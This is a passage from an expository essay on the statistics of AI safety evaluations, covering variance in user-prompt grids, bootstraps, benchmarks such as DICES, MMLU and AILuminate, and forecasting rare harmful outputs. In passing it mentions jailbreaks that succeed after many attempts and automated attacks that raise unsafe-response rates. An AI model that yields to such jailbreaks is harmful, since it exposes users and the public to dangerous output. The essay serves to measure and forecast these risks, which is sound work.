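| New users on new prompts | Users, prompts, cells | 0.31 |

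These figures are for averages over many new users or prompts. A forecast for a single new user or prompt is much less certain because individual rates vary. The standard deviation around the forecast is 1.4 percentage points for a user's rate and 3.2 points for a prompt's. When harm is this rare, most individual rates will be near zero and a few will be far above 1 percent.

In practice, analysts don't know the components in advance and must estimate them from the grid. In the example, the observed rates of the 50 users would have a standard deviation of about 1.6 percentage points, and those of the 200 prompts about 3.4. The analyst divides the variance of the user rates by 50 and the variance of the prompt rates by 200, then adds the two. Both terms include the random variation within cells, so the analyst subtracts it once to avoid counting it twice. McCullagh shows that the resulting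 estimate is unbiased. It can be negative by chance, so analysts usually set any negative component to zero.

### Resampling users and prompts

Analysts often use the *bootstrap* for statistics more complicated than an average. They draw many imitation datasets from the real one and see how much the result varies across them. With a grid, they have to decide what to redraw.

Redrawing single cells ignores the fact that cells share users and prompts. In the example it gives a standard error of about 0.10 percentage points, the same wrong answer as treating the conversations as independent. Owen (2007), in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, shows that this method understates users' contribution to the variance by a factor roughly equal to the number of cells per user, which is 200 here. For prompts the factor is about 50. The factors can be far larger in unbalanced data. In a Netflix dataset of 100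 million film ratings, they are about 646 for customers and 56,200 for films.

The pigeonhole bootstrap resamples whole rows and columns. In the example, the analyst draws 50 users with replacement, separately draws 200 prompts with replacement, and fills the new grid with the original cell for each user and prompt. A user drawn twice appears as two identical rows. McCullagh's exact formula for full grids implies a standard error of about 0.34 percentage points for this method, slightly above the correct 0.31.

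The excess arises because the method counts the variation within cells about three times. A user's observed rate includes chance variation from that user's cells, so redrawing users counts this variation once. Redrawing prompts counts it again, and it enters a third time through the particular combinations of users and prompts. The error is small as long as users or prompts differ appreciably. If neither differed at all, the estimated variance would be three times its true value. Owen shows that the method remains mildly conservative for very uneven data with many empty cells, and when some users are more variable than others.

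McCullagh also proved that no resampling scheme of this kind converges to the right variance for every grid with row and column symmetry. The estimate described above is the only unbiased one that is quadratic in the data and treats all rows alike and all columns alike. It can be negative, but the variance across resampled grids cannot, so no such scheme can reproduce it.

In some grids, the average does not follow a normal curve. Suppose half the users get harmful output only from one half of the prompts, and the other users get it only from the other half. All users then have the same average rate, and so do all prompts, so the user and prompt components are both zero. But the grid's average depends on the surplus of one kind of user multiplied by the surplus of one kind of prompt, and the product of two roughly normal quantities is not normally distributed. Menzel (2017) developed a bootstrap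 for data with dependence in two or more dimensions that becomes accurate for any fixed process, including this one, as the grid grows. If grids of this sort are possible, however, no single grid size is guaranteed to be large enough for every process.

Outside such cases, most large-sample theory still holds. Averages of separately exchangeable grids obey a central limit theorem under the same moment conditions as averages of independent data, and suitably adapted bootstraps converge. A developer who also uses several judges has a third crossed factor. For such data, Owen and Eckles (2011), in *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order*, give each user, prompt and judge a random weight instead of redrawing them, and weight each conversation by the product of the three.

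All these methods rely on the grid being large. Cheng and Barber prove bounds that hold for tables of any size and require only the symmetry of rows and columns. These bounds are much wider than those for independent cells, and they show with a simple example that this is unavoidable. If each row has its own coin toss and every cell in the row repeats the result, the table contains only as many independent observations as it has rows. In a safety test, each user would either always get harmful output or never get it, and the 10,000 conversations would amount to 50 independent observations, one per user.

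### A test with no harmful conversations

This extreme case matters most when the test finds no harm in any of the 10,000 conversations. Every user and every prompt then has an observed harm rate of zero, so all the estimated variance components are zero and the formula gives a standard error of zero, which is plainly wrong. The bootstraps give the same wrong answer because no resampled grid contains a harmful conversation.

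A better approach is to ask how high the true rate could be without making a clean test too surprising. The 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which a clean test would have a probability of 5 percent. With k independent observations, this is the p that solves (1 − p)^k = 0.05, which is roughly 3/k. The number of independent observations depends on what causes harm:

| What determines whether a conversation is harmful | Independent observations | 95 percent upper bound |
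|---|---|---|
| Each conversation separately | 10,000 | 0.03% |
| Only the prompt | 200 | 1.5% |
| Only the user | 50 | 5.8% |

The highest bound is almost 200 times the lowest, and the clean grid contains no evidence about which one is right. The developer could use variance components from an earlier model that did produce harm, but this assumes that the new model's failures follow a similar pattern. That assumption would fail if the developer had fixed a general weakness and left one that only a few skilled users can exploit.

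The 5.8 percent bound holds for any infinite separately exchangeable grid, whatever the pattern of harm. Pairing user 1 with prompt 1, user 2 with prompt 2, and so on up to user 50 gives 50 cells with no user or prompt in common. These cells are therefore independent given α, and each is harmful with probability h(α). The whole grid can be clean only if these cells are clean, so the probability of a clean test is at most (1 − h(α))^50. The bound depends on the shorter side of the grid, so the developer could lower it to 1.5 percent by testing 200 users on the same 200 prompts.

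Even a low rate may be unacceptable if it means that someone will come to serious harm. The developer may therefore want to know whether *any* later user will get a harmful output. Suppose n tested users and N later users are exchangeable, with every later user going through the same kind of session as the tested ones. Then

$$P(\text{no tested user gets harmful output, but some later user does})\le\frac{N}{n+N}.$$

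The proof does not need an infinite population. If nobody among the n + N users gets harmful output, the event does not occur. Otherwise, we pick one of those who do at random. By exchangeability, this person is equally likely to be any of the n + N users. The event requires this person to be one of the later users, which has probability N/(n + N).

With 50 tested users and 5 later ones, the bound is 5/55, or about 9 percent. With a million later users it is 99.995 percent, which rules out practically nothing. To lower it to 5 percent, the developer would have to test 19 users for every later one. Assuming that the users come from an infinite exchangeable population helps little, since the bound for a million later users only falls to about 99.95 percent. A model that gives harmful output to one user in 100,000 comes close to this bound. It would almost certainly pass a test on 50 people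 and then harm about ten in a million.

A small bound can also mislead. It limits the probability that a clean test *and* later harm both happen, not the probability of later harm given a clean test. Suppose exactly one of the 55 users is certain to get harmful output, and nobody knows which. The test has a 9 percent chance of being clean, and if it is clean, one of the five later users is certain to get harmful output. A developer can use the 9 percent figure to judge the rule "release the model if the test is clean" before testing. After a clean result, the developer can't estimate the remaining risk from that figure without some prior belief about how common harm is.

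### The DICES ratings

DICES-350, described in *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), is one of the few public safety datasets with a full grid. In it, 123 people in the United States each rated the same 350 conversations between a person and a chatbot. Removing 19 raters for low-quality work left 104 people and 36,400 overall ratings. Just over 60 percent of these were "safe", 33 percent "unsafe" and 6 percent "unsure". Raters answered 16 detailed questions about each conversation, and a "yes" to any of them made the overall rating "unsafe".

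The rows and columns differ from those of the developer's test. The raters read conversations that other people had already had with the chatbot, so a new row is a new judge, and the spread between rows reflects how people judge safety, not how they provoke harmful output. Each rater judged each conversation only once, so the ratings cannot separate a rater's settled view of a conversation from a careless answer.

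The number of ratings still makes the estimate look more precise than it is. If all 36,400 were independent, the 33 percent figure would have a standard error of 0.25 percentage points. If instead raters account for 10 percent of the variance and conversations for 16 percent, and both are random samples, the standard error would be about 1.8 percentage points, and the 36,400 ratings would give about as much precision as 700 independent ones. The figure for conversations is a guess based on medical data. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) found that the criterion physicians were applying explained about 16 percent of the variance in whether an answer met it.

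*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this matters for comparisons between models. The paper used the DICES ratings to simulate two models and tested whether their accuracy differed significantly. One model gave responses redrawn from the human ratings, and the other did the same with 30 percent of its responses randomly altered. With 5,000 ratings, redrawing whole raters and whole conversations, as in the pigeonhole bootstrap, gave a p-value of 0.045. Redrawing raters separately within each conversation, without recording who gave which rating, gave 0.019.

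With only 20 percent of the responses altered, the gap was wider. Ignoring raters' identities produced a significant difference in accuracy with 25,000 ratings, while keeping them produced none even with 50,000. In a separate dataset of toxic comments, where the same people rated batches of 20 comments, accounting for the batches raised the number of ratings needed for accuracy from 500 to 2,500. These results come from simulated models with artificial errors, so the exact numbers will not carry over to other tests. But they confirm that treating one person's ratings as if they came from many people understates the uncertainty.

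### Quotas for raters and adversarial conversations

Aroyo and colleagues planned for equal numbers of raters in each of 12 groups, which combined three age ranges with four racial or ethnic categories. The final pool of 104 was less even, with 49 members of Generation Z, 28 millennials and 27 older people. By race or ethnicity, 25 were white, 23 Black, 22 Latine, 21 Asian and 13 multiracial.

The groups differed in how much their members agreed with one another, but the ranking depends on the measure. Latine raters agreed significantly more than the others as measured by inter-rater reliability. White raters agreed most and multiracial raters least as measured by the share of raters who chose the most popular answer. Chance tends to inflate this share in small groups, so the low agreement among the 13 multiracial raters is probably not due to their small number. The paper also reports that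 some demographic characteristics influence perceptions of safety more than others.

The full grid makes comparisons between groups fairer because everyone rated the same conversations. If the sample happens to contain many alarming conversations, the "unsafe" rate rises in every group, and most of the effect cancels out in a comparison. But the variation between raters remains, so if raters account for 10 percent of the variance, as assumed above, the difference between the Asian and Black groups would have a standard error of at least 4.5 percentage points, no matter how many conversations were added.

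Quotas let analysts compare small groups, but they also change the population that the overall average describes. Generation Z has nearly half the weight in the DICES average, whatever its share of the public. An analyst who knows the population shares can correct for this by reweighting the groups, provided that the raters within each group are exchangeable with the other people in it. Assuming so is still a judgement about who volunteers for rating work, because a quota fixes how many people come from each group but not how they are chosen.

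Judging by the counts before and after, the quality filter also removed 14 of the 61 men but only 5 of the 62 women, and none of the 22 Latine raters. Aroyo and colleagues looked for people who worked suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same rating. This is a sensible way to find careless raters, but it selects rows partly by the ratings in them, and it could have dropped someone who sincerely considered every conversation safe. Strictly, the results extend only to new raters who would pass the same filter.

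The choice of conversations limits the results much more. They came from about 8,000 conversations in which people were instructed to provoke the chatbot into an unsafe answer. The researchers chose them so that about half were already labeled "safe" and half "unsafe", which means they selected the columns by something very close to the outcome. The 33 percent figure is an average over a mixture the researchers set, so it does not estimate how often the chatbot gave unsafe answers, even when people were trying to provoke them.

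Suppose conversations labeled "unsafe" drew unsafe ratings 50 percent of the time and those labeled "safe" drew them 16 percent of the time, which would average to the observed 33 percent in a sample split evenly between the two. If only a tenth of the full collection were labeled "unsafe", its overall rate would be about 19 percent. The even split also inflates the variance between the two kinds of conversation, which in this example is 2.8 times as large in the sample as in the full collection. An analyst should therefore not use variance components from DICES to plan a test on ordinary prompts.

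The shared factor α also matters here, because it includes the definition of "unsafe". Trust and safety experts also labelled all 350 conversations. They chose "unsafe" where the crowd's majority chose "safe" in 30 percent of conversations, and the reverse in 4 percent, so using the experts' labels instead raises the share of unsafe conversations by 26 percentage points. Adding raters from the same pool would make the estimate of the crowd's verdict more precise but would not bring it closer to the experts' verdict.

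## Fixed question sets: MMLU, the NIST method and the AILuminate safety grades

Most published tests of language models involve no users. A program sends each prompt straight to the model, perhaps several times, and another program marks the responses. The evaluation grid then has a single row. If each prompt gets several responses, the results have the same symmetry as the flips of the souvenir pennies, with prompts as the pennies and responses as the flips. The formula for the variance of the average no longer has a term for users. It still has a term for prompts, which is harder to justify than before because somebody wrote or picked the prompts.

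### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), NIST report AI 800-3, tested 22 frontier models on three sets of questions. GPQA-Diamond has hard questions in physics, chemistry and biology; BIG-Bench Hard contains reasoning tasks; and Global-MMLU Lite covers several languages. All three are scored by counting correct answers, but the same statistics apply to counts of harmful answers.

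Suppose a set has n questions and the model answers each one R times. Let σ²_q be the variance between questions in the model's chance of a correct answer, and σ²_r the average variance between repeated answers to the same question. The score then has a variance of

$$\frac{\sigma_r^2}{nR}\ \text{ for benchmark accuracy,}\qquad \frac{\sigma_q^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma_r^2}{nR}\ \text{ for generalized accuracy.}$$

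A common shortcut for estimating the standard error is to divide the standard deviation of the n results by √n. The result includes variance both from differences between questions and from varying answers to the same question. NIST therefore finds the shortcut valid for generalized accuracy, but for benchmark accuracy it gives confidence intervals that are too wide.

This also explains why two models can differ significantly on one measure and not on the other. Suppose model A scores 72 percent and model B 68 percent on the same 200 questions, with ten answers to each. If σ²_r is 0.08 for both, the 4-point gap has a standard error of 0.9 points for benchmark accuracy, so A is clearly better on this set. But A's lead may depend on which questions were chosen. If the gap between the models has a standard deviation of 35 points from question to question, its standard error for generalized accuracy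 is 2.6 points, and a different 200 questions could have put B ahead. Even unlimited answers to each question would only reduce that standard error to 2.5 points. If A led by the same margin on every question, both standard errors would be 0.9 points.

Keller and colleagues recommend analysing such data with a *generalized linear mixed model*. In a simple version, the chance p_kj that model k answers question j correctly satisfies

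$$\log\frac{p_{kj}}{1-p_{kj}}=a_k-d_j,$$

where a_k is the model's ability and d_j is the question's difficulty, drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. Generalized accuracy is the average of p over that curve. A model with an ability of 1 has a 73 percent chance on a question of average difficulty, but if difficulties have a standard deviation of 2, its generalized accuracy is only about 65 percent.

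The Aldous–Hoover formula allows any function of a question's hidden number, whereas this model assumes one particular function and one distribution of difficulties. These added assumptions make the intervals narrower. NIST reports that well-specified mixed models gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy to simpler methods, with less uncertainty, and that the fitted model provides some ways to check its assumptions.

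For rare harms, the choice of curve matters more. Suppose a typical prompt has a 0.1 percent chance of a harmful response, and the log-odds vary between prompts with a standard deviation of 3. The average rate is then about 2.5 percent, and three quarters of it comes from the most dangerous 7 percent of prompts. A test of 200 prompts would include about 14 of these, too few to show whether a bell curve fits the dangerous end of the distribution.

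A developer can also use the fitted models to decide what kind of data to collect. The tested models averaged about 83 percent on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about a table of penguins and the other about logical fallacies. Performance varied more from question to question on the penguin task, while repeated answers to the same question varied more on the fallacy task. A developer estimating generalized accuracy would therefore do better to write more penguin questions, but might learn a fair amount about fallacies by repeating the existing questions.

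The difficulty labels that question writers gave to GPQA-Diamond questions were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. Judging whether safety prompts are exchangeable depends on judging which prompts are alike for a model, and the people who write those prompts may be no better at that than the GPQA-Diamond writers were at judging difficulty.

### Sampling and mixture fluctuations in MMLU

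Lin and colleagues use de Finetti's theorem to approach the same problem. They gave six small open models (0.6 to 9 billion parameters) all 14,042 multiple-choice questions in MMLU, a widely used test of 57 academic and professional subjects.

Let X̄ be the average of n exchangeable yes/no outcomes with hidden rate θ. Its distance from its expected value has two parts:

$$\bar X-E\bar X=(\bar X-\theta)+(\theta-E\theta).$$

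The *sampling fluctuation*, X̄ − θ, arises because n outcomes do not reveal θ exactly. The *latent mixture fluctuation*, θ − Eθ, arises because θ itself could have been different. Whatever θ is, the sampling fluctuation averages to zero, so the two parts are uncorrelated and their variances add:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar X)=\frac{E[\theta(1-\theta)]}{n}+\mathrm{Var}(\theta).$$

For the two coins that land heads 10 and 50 percent of the time, this is 0.17/n + 0.04. After ten thousand tosses, the first term is almost zero, but the second is still 0.04 because every toss uses the same coin.

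The second term does not matter if both sides of a comparison share θ. Suppose a developer runs n randomly chosen questions to save money and wants to know the score on all N. Both averages have expected value θ, so their difference has expected value zero for every θ. In that difference, each chosen question has weight 1/n − 1/N and each of the others has weight −1/N, and these weights sum to zero. Lin and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

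$$|\bar X_n-\bar X_N|\le\sqrt{\frac{N-n}{2nN}\,\ln\frac{2}{\delta}}.$$

They compared this guarantee with the errors from random subsets of the MMLU results:

| Questions in the subset | Guaranteed 95 percent margin (points) | Actual 95 percent error, average of six models (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 8.51 | 5.85 |
| 1,000 | 4.14 | 2.86 |
| 5,000 | 1.54 | 1.06 |
| 10,000 | 0.73 | 0.50 |

The result here depends almost entirely on selecting the questions at random. Lin and colleagues quote an older inequality for sampling without replacement that also gives 1.54 points for 5,000 questions, and it does not require MMLU to be part of an infinite sequence.

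The cancellation extends to further questions with the same θ, but not to questions with a new θ. In MMLU, each subject has its own rate. Gemma 2 9B, for example, scored 39 percent in its worst subject and 95 percent in its best, and we could not learn its rate in a 58th subject by adding questions to the existing 57. Lin and colleagues therefore sort the subjects into four domains, such as the humanities, and treat the subjects within a domain as exchangeable. The differences between subjects, which are a mixture fluctuation at the level of questions, then become a sampling fluctuation at the level of the domain. They average out over 57 subjects instead of 14,042 questions.

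| Model | Average subject score | 95 percent margin, questions independent (points) | 95 percent margin, subjects also vary (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 46.5% | 0.82 | 3.29 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 54.6% | 0.83 | 4.79 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 59.5% | 0.82 | 5.20 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 60.3% | 0.82 | 4.01 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 72.5% | 0.75 | 5.26 |
| Qwen3 8B | 76.4% | 0.72 | 4.70 |

The wider margins are four to seven times the usual ones. Some of the increase comes from slack in the inequality, but most does not, since dividing the standard deviation of each model's subject scores by √57 and multiplying by 1.96 still gives margins of 2.5 to 4.4 points. In other respects the wider margins are too narrow, because their calculation holds the four domains fixed and leaves out the uncertainty in the fitted spread of the subjects.

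Lin and colleagues also looked for signs that the assumed symmetry is wrong. Infinite exchangeability rules out a negative covariance between two questions from the same subject, but a single run of the test isn't enough to estimate the covariance for a particular pair, because each model answers each question only once. They therefore used scores for whole subjects, splitting each subject's questions into two random halves and correlating the two sets of scores within each domain. The correlations, averaged over 500 splits, ranged from 0.66 to 0.95.

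They state that these diagnostics "are not formal tests of infinite extendibility". The high correlations show that the differences between subjects are stable, which is good evidence against treating all 14,042 questions as independent draws at a single rate. But they are not evidence about subjects outside MMLU's 57. If MMLU's creators had deliberately left out every subject in which language models do badly, the halves of the remaining subjects would correlate just as well.

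### What an AILuminate grade covers

AILuminate is a safety benchmark from MLCommons, a nonprofit industry association. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes version 1.0. In 2026, MLCommons still listed that version as its safety test, alongside a draft jailbreak test numbered 0.5. Version 1.1 added French (insideHPC, *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities*, February 2025).

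The English benchmark has 24,000 prompts, half for practice and half for an official test that MLCommons keeps secret. Each half has 1,000 prompts for each of 12 hazards. Five hazards can lead to physical harm: indiscriminate weapons, violent crime, sexual crime, child sexual exploitation, and suicide or self-harm. Another five usually do not: hate, defamation, privacy breaches, intellectual property violations and nonviolent crime. The last two, pornographic content and advice without a disclaimer on subjects such as health or law, are harmful only in some contexts. The prompts are written as if by malicious or vulnerable people who either ask directly or use simple tricks, such as posing as a safety researcher. A group of language models classifies each response by whether it breaks the rules for its hazard.

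Most grades compare a system's share of violating responses with a reference score. The reference is the worse score of the two best systems with fewer than 15 billion parameters and relatively open weights.

| Grade | Share of violating responses |
|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1 percent |
| Very Good | At most half the reference |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference |
| Fair | From 1.5 to just under 3 times the reference |
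| Poor | At least 3 times the reference |

A system can therefore earn a "Good" grade with a high rate of violating responses. On MLCommons' *GPT-4o mini (API)* results page, the "Good" band for child sexual exploitation runs from 11.3 to 33.8 percent, which implies a reference rate of about 22.5 percent. The same system would get a worse grade if the reference systems improved.

MLCommons drew the practice and official sets at random from one pool of prompts. The two sets are therefore exchangeable by design, and a developer can use the practice score to forecast the official one. At a rate of 3 percent, the two scores should usually agree within about 0.4 percentage points. Having two such sets also allows a formal test of exchangeability, which the MMLU data did not. If a system does much worse on the official prompts, its developer has probably tuned it on the practice ones. MLCommons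 keeps more prompts in reserve to check for such overfitting.

The pool itself is not a random sample from a larger set of prompts. MLCommons invited six organisations to submit proposals, scored them and hired three, which each wrote roughly a third of the prompts. When the results are extended to prompts from a fourth supplier, suppliers matter in the same way as subjects do in MMLU. Suppose a system gave violating responses to 2, 3 and 4 percent of the three suppliers' prompts. Treating the 12,000 official prompts as independent gives an estimate of 3 percent with a margin of error of 0.3 percentage points. Treating the suppliers as a random sample of three widens the margin to 2.5 points, and even that is optimistic because MLCommons chose the suppliers on merit.

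Extending a grade to the public's prompts requires more assumptions. AILuminate gives all 12 hazards equal weight, but real users will bring up some far more often than others. Most of their prompts will involve none. The benchmark also uses single prompts and leaves out expert attackers. Ghosh and colleagues expect such attackers would get a substantially higher rate of unsafe responses. In one of their exploratory studies, an automated method raised the effectiveness of prompts from 8 to 78 percent in fewer than five steps. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also found that safety fell in every model tested with jailbreak prompts.

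Ghosh and colleagues consider evaluator errors the largest current source of uncertainty. These errors belong to the shared factor α, so adding prompts does not reduce them. The evaluator rarely passes a violating response but often flags a harmless one. Ghosh and colleagues argue that comparing a system with the reference largely corrects for this bias, because the reference's score has the same bias. But a shared error that nearly cancels in a difference need not cancel in a ratio. Suppose the true rates are 1 percent for a system and 2 percent for the reference, and the evaluator also flags 2 percent of harmless responses. The measured rates are then about 3 and 4 percent. The ratio rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the system gets "Good" instead of "Very Good".

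For a single hazard, "Excellent" allows at most one violating response in 1,000. Even with a perfect evaluator and random prompts, one violation in 1,000 responses is compatible with a true rate of nearly 0.5 percent. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* warns that the tests have only "negative predictive power", so a good result means just that they found no critical weakness.

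### Hierarchical models and the objection to authored questions

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has developed a more general way to analyse data with several levels. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) models repeated answers within questions, questions within topics and topics within broader domains, often for several language models at once. Unlike the method used to calculate the MMLU margins, it is Bayesian, so the analyst has to state a prior distribution for every unknown.

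Its main practical benefit is *partial pooling*, in which each group's estimate also uses data from the other groups. Suppose harm rates average 3 percent across hazards, with a standard deviation of 1 point between hazards. If 4 of 50 prompts about one hazard produce harmful responses, the raw rate is 8 percent, but partial pooling gives about 3.7 percent because 50 prompts are weak evidence. If 80 of 1,000 prompts do, the raw rate is still 8 percent, but the estimate is about 6.9 percent. Luettgau and colleagues recommend the method especially for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points, which are common when a single task can cost hundreds of dollars.

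Partial pooling assumes that the groups are exchangeable. If the developer knows that the 50 prompts concern a hazard for which the model had no safety training, pulling the estimate towards the average of the other hazards could hide a serious problem. An analyst who anticipates this could add safety training to the statistical model as an explanatory variable.

The method also replaces a pass or fail with a probability. Luettgau and colleagues point out that if the threshold for concern is 25 percent, it makes little sense to call 24.9 percent harmless and 25.1 percent risky. AILuminate has the same problem at its grade boundaries, and Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that the error band around a result can span several grades. The probability that the system's rate is below half the reference rate would be more informative than the label "Very Good".

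A more basic objection to all of these models is that benchmark questions are not a random sample of anything. People write them or select them from existing material, so a standard error for "similar questions" describes a random draw that never took place. MLCommons attributes part of its uncertainty to the selection of prompts "from an infinite space of possible prompts", but no one sampled from that space, and it is not clear what distribution one would use. NIST itself has noted that some evaluation results are "unjustifiably generalized", and that claims about a system's abilities often do not match what the benchmark measures.

 

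Keller and colleagues recommend stating the assumptions, and NIST urges evaluators to disclose which statistical model they use and what it assumes. Disclosure does not turn authored questions into a random sample, but critics can test an estimate if it applies to a specific population of questions. A population of "similar" questions can be so vague that no result could contradict the estimate. For AILuminate, the population might be the prompts that qualified suppliers would write under the same instructions. MLCommons could then hire a fourth supplier, use the first three suppliers' prompts to forecast the system's rate on the new ones, and check whether the result fell within the stated margin.

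## Forecasting rare harmful outputs by sampling each prompt many times

Suppose the developer draws 1,000 prompts at random from a large pool, sends each to the model once and sees no harmful output. The true rate could still be as high as 0.3 percent, or 3,000 harmful outputs in a million prompts. The test reveals little else, because one try usually can't distinguish a prompt that the model always refuses from one that produces harm once in 50 tries. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes a jailbreak (a way of getting round a model's safety training) that fails in thousands of test attempts but works after a million. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) propose measuring how close each prompt comes to producing harm and extrapolating from the closest ones.

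### Elicitation probabilities and three measures of risk

If the developer samples many responses to each prompt, the results form a row-exchangeable grid with prompts as rows and responses as columns. The hidden rate of a row is the prompt's *elicitation probability*, the chance that one sampled response to it shows the behaviour in question. Jones and colleagues use it to define three measures of the risk from n later prompts with elicitation probabilities p₁, …, pₙ:

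| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | The largest of p₁, …, pₙ |
| Behaviour frequency | The share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold, such as 0.5 |
| Aggregate risk | The chance of at least one harmful output if each prompt gets one response: 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ) |

Aggregate risk can be high even if no single prompt is dangerous. If each of a million prompts has an elicitation probability of one in a million, the aggregate risk is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000, or about 63 percent. If each probability is one in ten million, the aggregate risk is 9.5 percent, and if each is one in 100,000, it is above 99.99 percent.

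The average rate of harmful outputs is enough to calculate the chance of getting at least one when every prompt is new, but not when someone keeps repeating one prompt. Suppose the average is 0.1 percent. If every prompt has that rate, 1,000 tries with one prompt have a 63 percent chance of producing at least one harmful output. If one prompt in 1,000 always produces a harmful output and the others never do, 1,000 tries with a randomly chosen prompt have only a 0.1 percent chance.

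### The straight-line forecast

Jones and colleagues first convert each elicitation probability p to a score,

$$\psi=-\log(-\log p),$$

using natural logarithms. A probability of 0.01 percent has a score of −2.22, 10 percent has −0.83 and 90 percent has 2.25. Let S(ψ) be the share of prompts that score above ψ. The method assumes that among the highest scores, log S is a straight-line function of the score:

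$$\log S(\psi)\approx a\psi+b.$$

To find a and b, the analyst ranks the scores of the m tested prompts and takes the ten highest. The i-th highest score gets an estimated S of i/(m + 1), and ordinary least squares fits a line through the ten points. The analyst then extends the line to S = 1/n, the level that one prompt in n exceeds, and solves for the score:

$$\psi(n)=-\frac{\log n+b}{a}.$$

The formula printed in the paper has the wrong sign in front of b. Converting back with p = exp(−exp(−ψ)) gives the forecast of the worst-query risk for n prompts. To forecast the behaviour frequency, the analyst starts from the threshold and reads the same line in the other direction. For the aggregate risk, the analyst simulates a deployment, drawing ordinary prompts from the test results and the most dangerous ones from the line.

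For example, suppose a test of 1,000 prompts gives a line with a = −3.32 and b = −14.28. The ten highest scores cover roughly the first two rows of this table, and the rest is extrapolation:

| One prompt in | Elicitation probability of at least |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.000001% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 32% |

As powers of ten, these probabilities are 10⁻⁸, 10⁻⁴, 10⁻², 10⁻¹ and 10⁻⁰·⁵, so the exponent halves each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. The worst prompt in the test would probably have produced no harmful responses in 1,000 tries, but the forecast for 100,000 prompts includes one that produces harm a tenth of the time.

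### Which steps exchangeability supports

The argument that compared tested users with later ones also applies to prompts. If m tested prompts and n later ones are exchangeable, and no two have the same elicitation probability, the prompt with the highest elicitation probability is among the later ones with probability n/(m + n). With 1,000 tested prompts and 90,000 later ones, that is 98.9 percent. Some later prompt will therefore almost certainly be worse than every tested one, but exchangeability gives no information about how much worse.

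As in the full grid, exchangeability also supports estimating the average rate for a fixed α, which here is the average elicitation probability p̄ in the population. The average over the tested prompts is an unbiased estimate of p̄. If each of n new prompts gets one response, the chance of at least one harmful output is 1 − (1 − p̄)ⁿ.

An unbiased estimate can still be far too low in most tests. If the line in the example is exactly right, p̄ is about 5.7 in a million, and 99 percent of it comes from the most dangerous thousandth of prompts. A test of 1,000 prompts contains about one of these, usually one of the milder ones, so the test average is typically almost 20 times too low. A developer who relied on it would estimate a roughly 25 percent chance of any harm in a million prompts, when the true chance is 99.7 percent. The estimate is unbiased only because an occasional test includes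 a very dangerous prompt and gives a figure that is much too high.

A better forecast requires an assumption about prompts more dangerous than any in the test. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, provides some support for the straight line. For a wide range of distributions, the distribution of the suitably rescaled maximum of many independent draws approaches one of three forms. One is the *Gumbel distribution*, whose log S is nearly straight at high values, so Jones and colleagues call their procedure the Gumbel-tail method. They expect this form by analogy with training, where the logarithm of a model's error falls roughly in a straight line as the logarithm of computing power grows. They suggest that taking the worst of more and more prompts is a similar kind of optimisation.

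The maxima of a normal distribution also approach the Gumbel form, although its log S keeps bending downwards. Jones and colleagues use this distribution as their baseline, assuming that the scores of all the tested prompts are normally distributed, or equivalently that −log p is log-normal. Extreme value theory is compatible with both methods, so it does not settle which to use, even though their forecasts differ greatly.

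### Results for misuse prompts

The main experiment used requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. For each of 19 topics, a version of Claude without safety training wrote 100,000 prompts, all from the same instructions. Jones and colleagues divided these into test sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts and deployment sets of 10,000 to 90,000. They ran the worst-query forecasts on four models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models.

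They measured error as the distance between the base-10 logarithms of the forecast and the actual value, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten:

| Quantity | Mean error, straight line | Mean error, log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk, 1,000 tested prompts | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50, although 72 percent of the worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28 percent must have been wrong by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude. A developer would therefore usually get a helpful forecast but sometimes a very wrong one, and the method gives no margin of error to show which is which. Jones and colleagues separately report that 86 percent of misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten when they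 used 900 prompts to forecast the risk for 90,000.

Larger tests helped the straight-line fit much more than the baseline. When the number of tested prompts rose from 100 to 1,000, the straight-line fit's mean error for worst-query risk fell from 2.0 to 1.3, while the baseline's fell by less than 0.1. For behaviour frequency, the baseline's error even rose, from 3.3 to 4.0. The baseline fits all the scores, so most of the extra data improve its description of ordinary prompts, which may have little to do with the dangerous ones.

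The straight-line fit underestimated the worst-query risk in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for the baseline. Jones and colleagues note that an unbiased method should do so half the time. But the method estimates the risk level that one prompt in n exceeds, and the worst of n prompts exceeds that level 63 percent of the time. Even an exact estimate of that level would have underestimated the worst-query risk in 63 percent of cases, so the fitted lines must have been too high.

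*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) explains why the fitted forecast rises too fast as n grows. The method treats the highest of m scores as a one-in-(m + 1) event, but on a logarithmic scale it is on average rarer than that. Even if the true tail is exactly straight, the average forecast for a deployment 100 times the size of the test matches the expected worst score in a deployment about 460 times the size of the test. The error is on the side of caution, but its size depends on the sizes of the two sets, so it is not a dependable safety margin.

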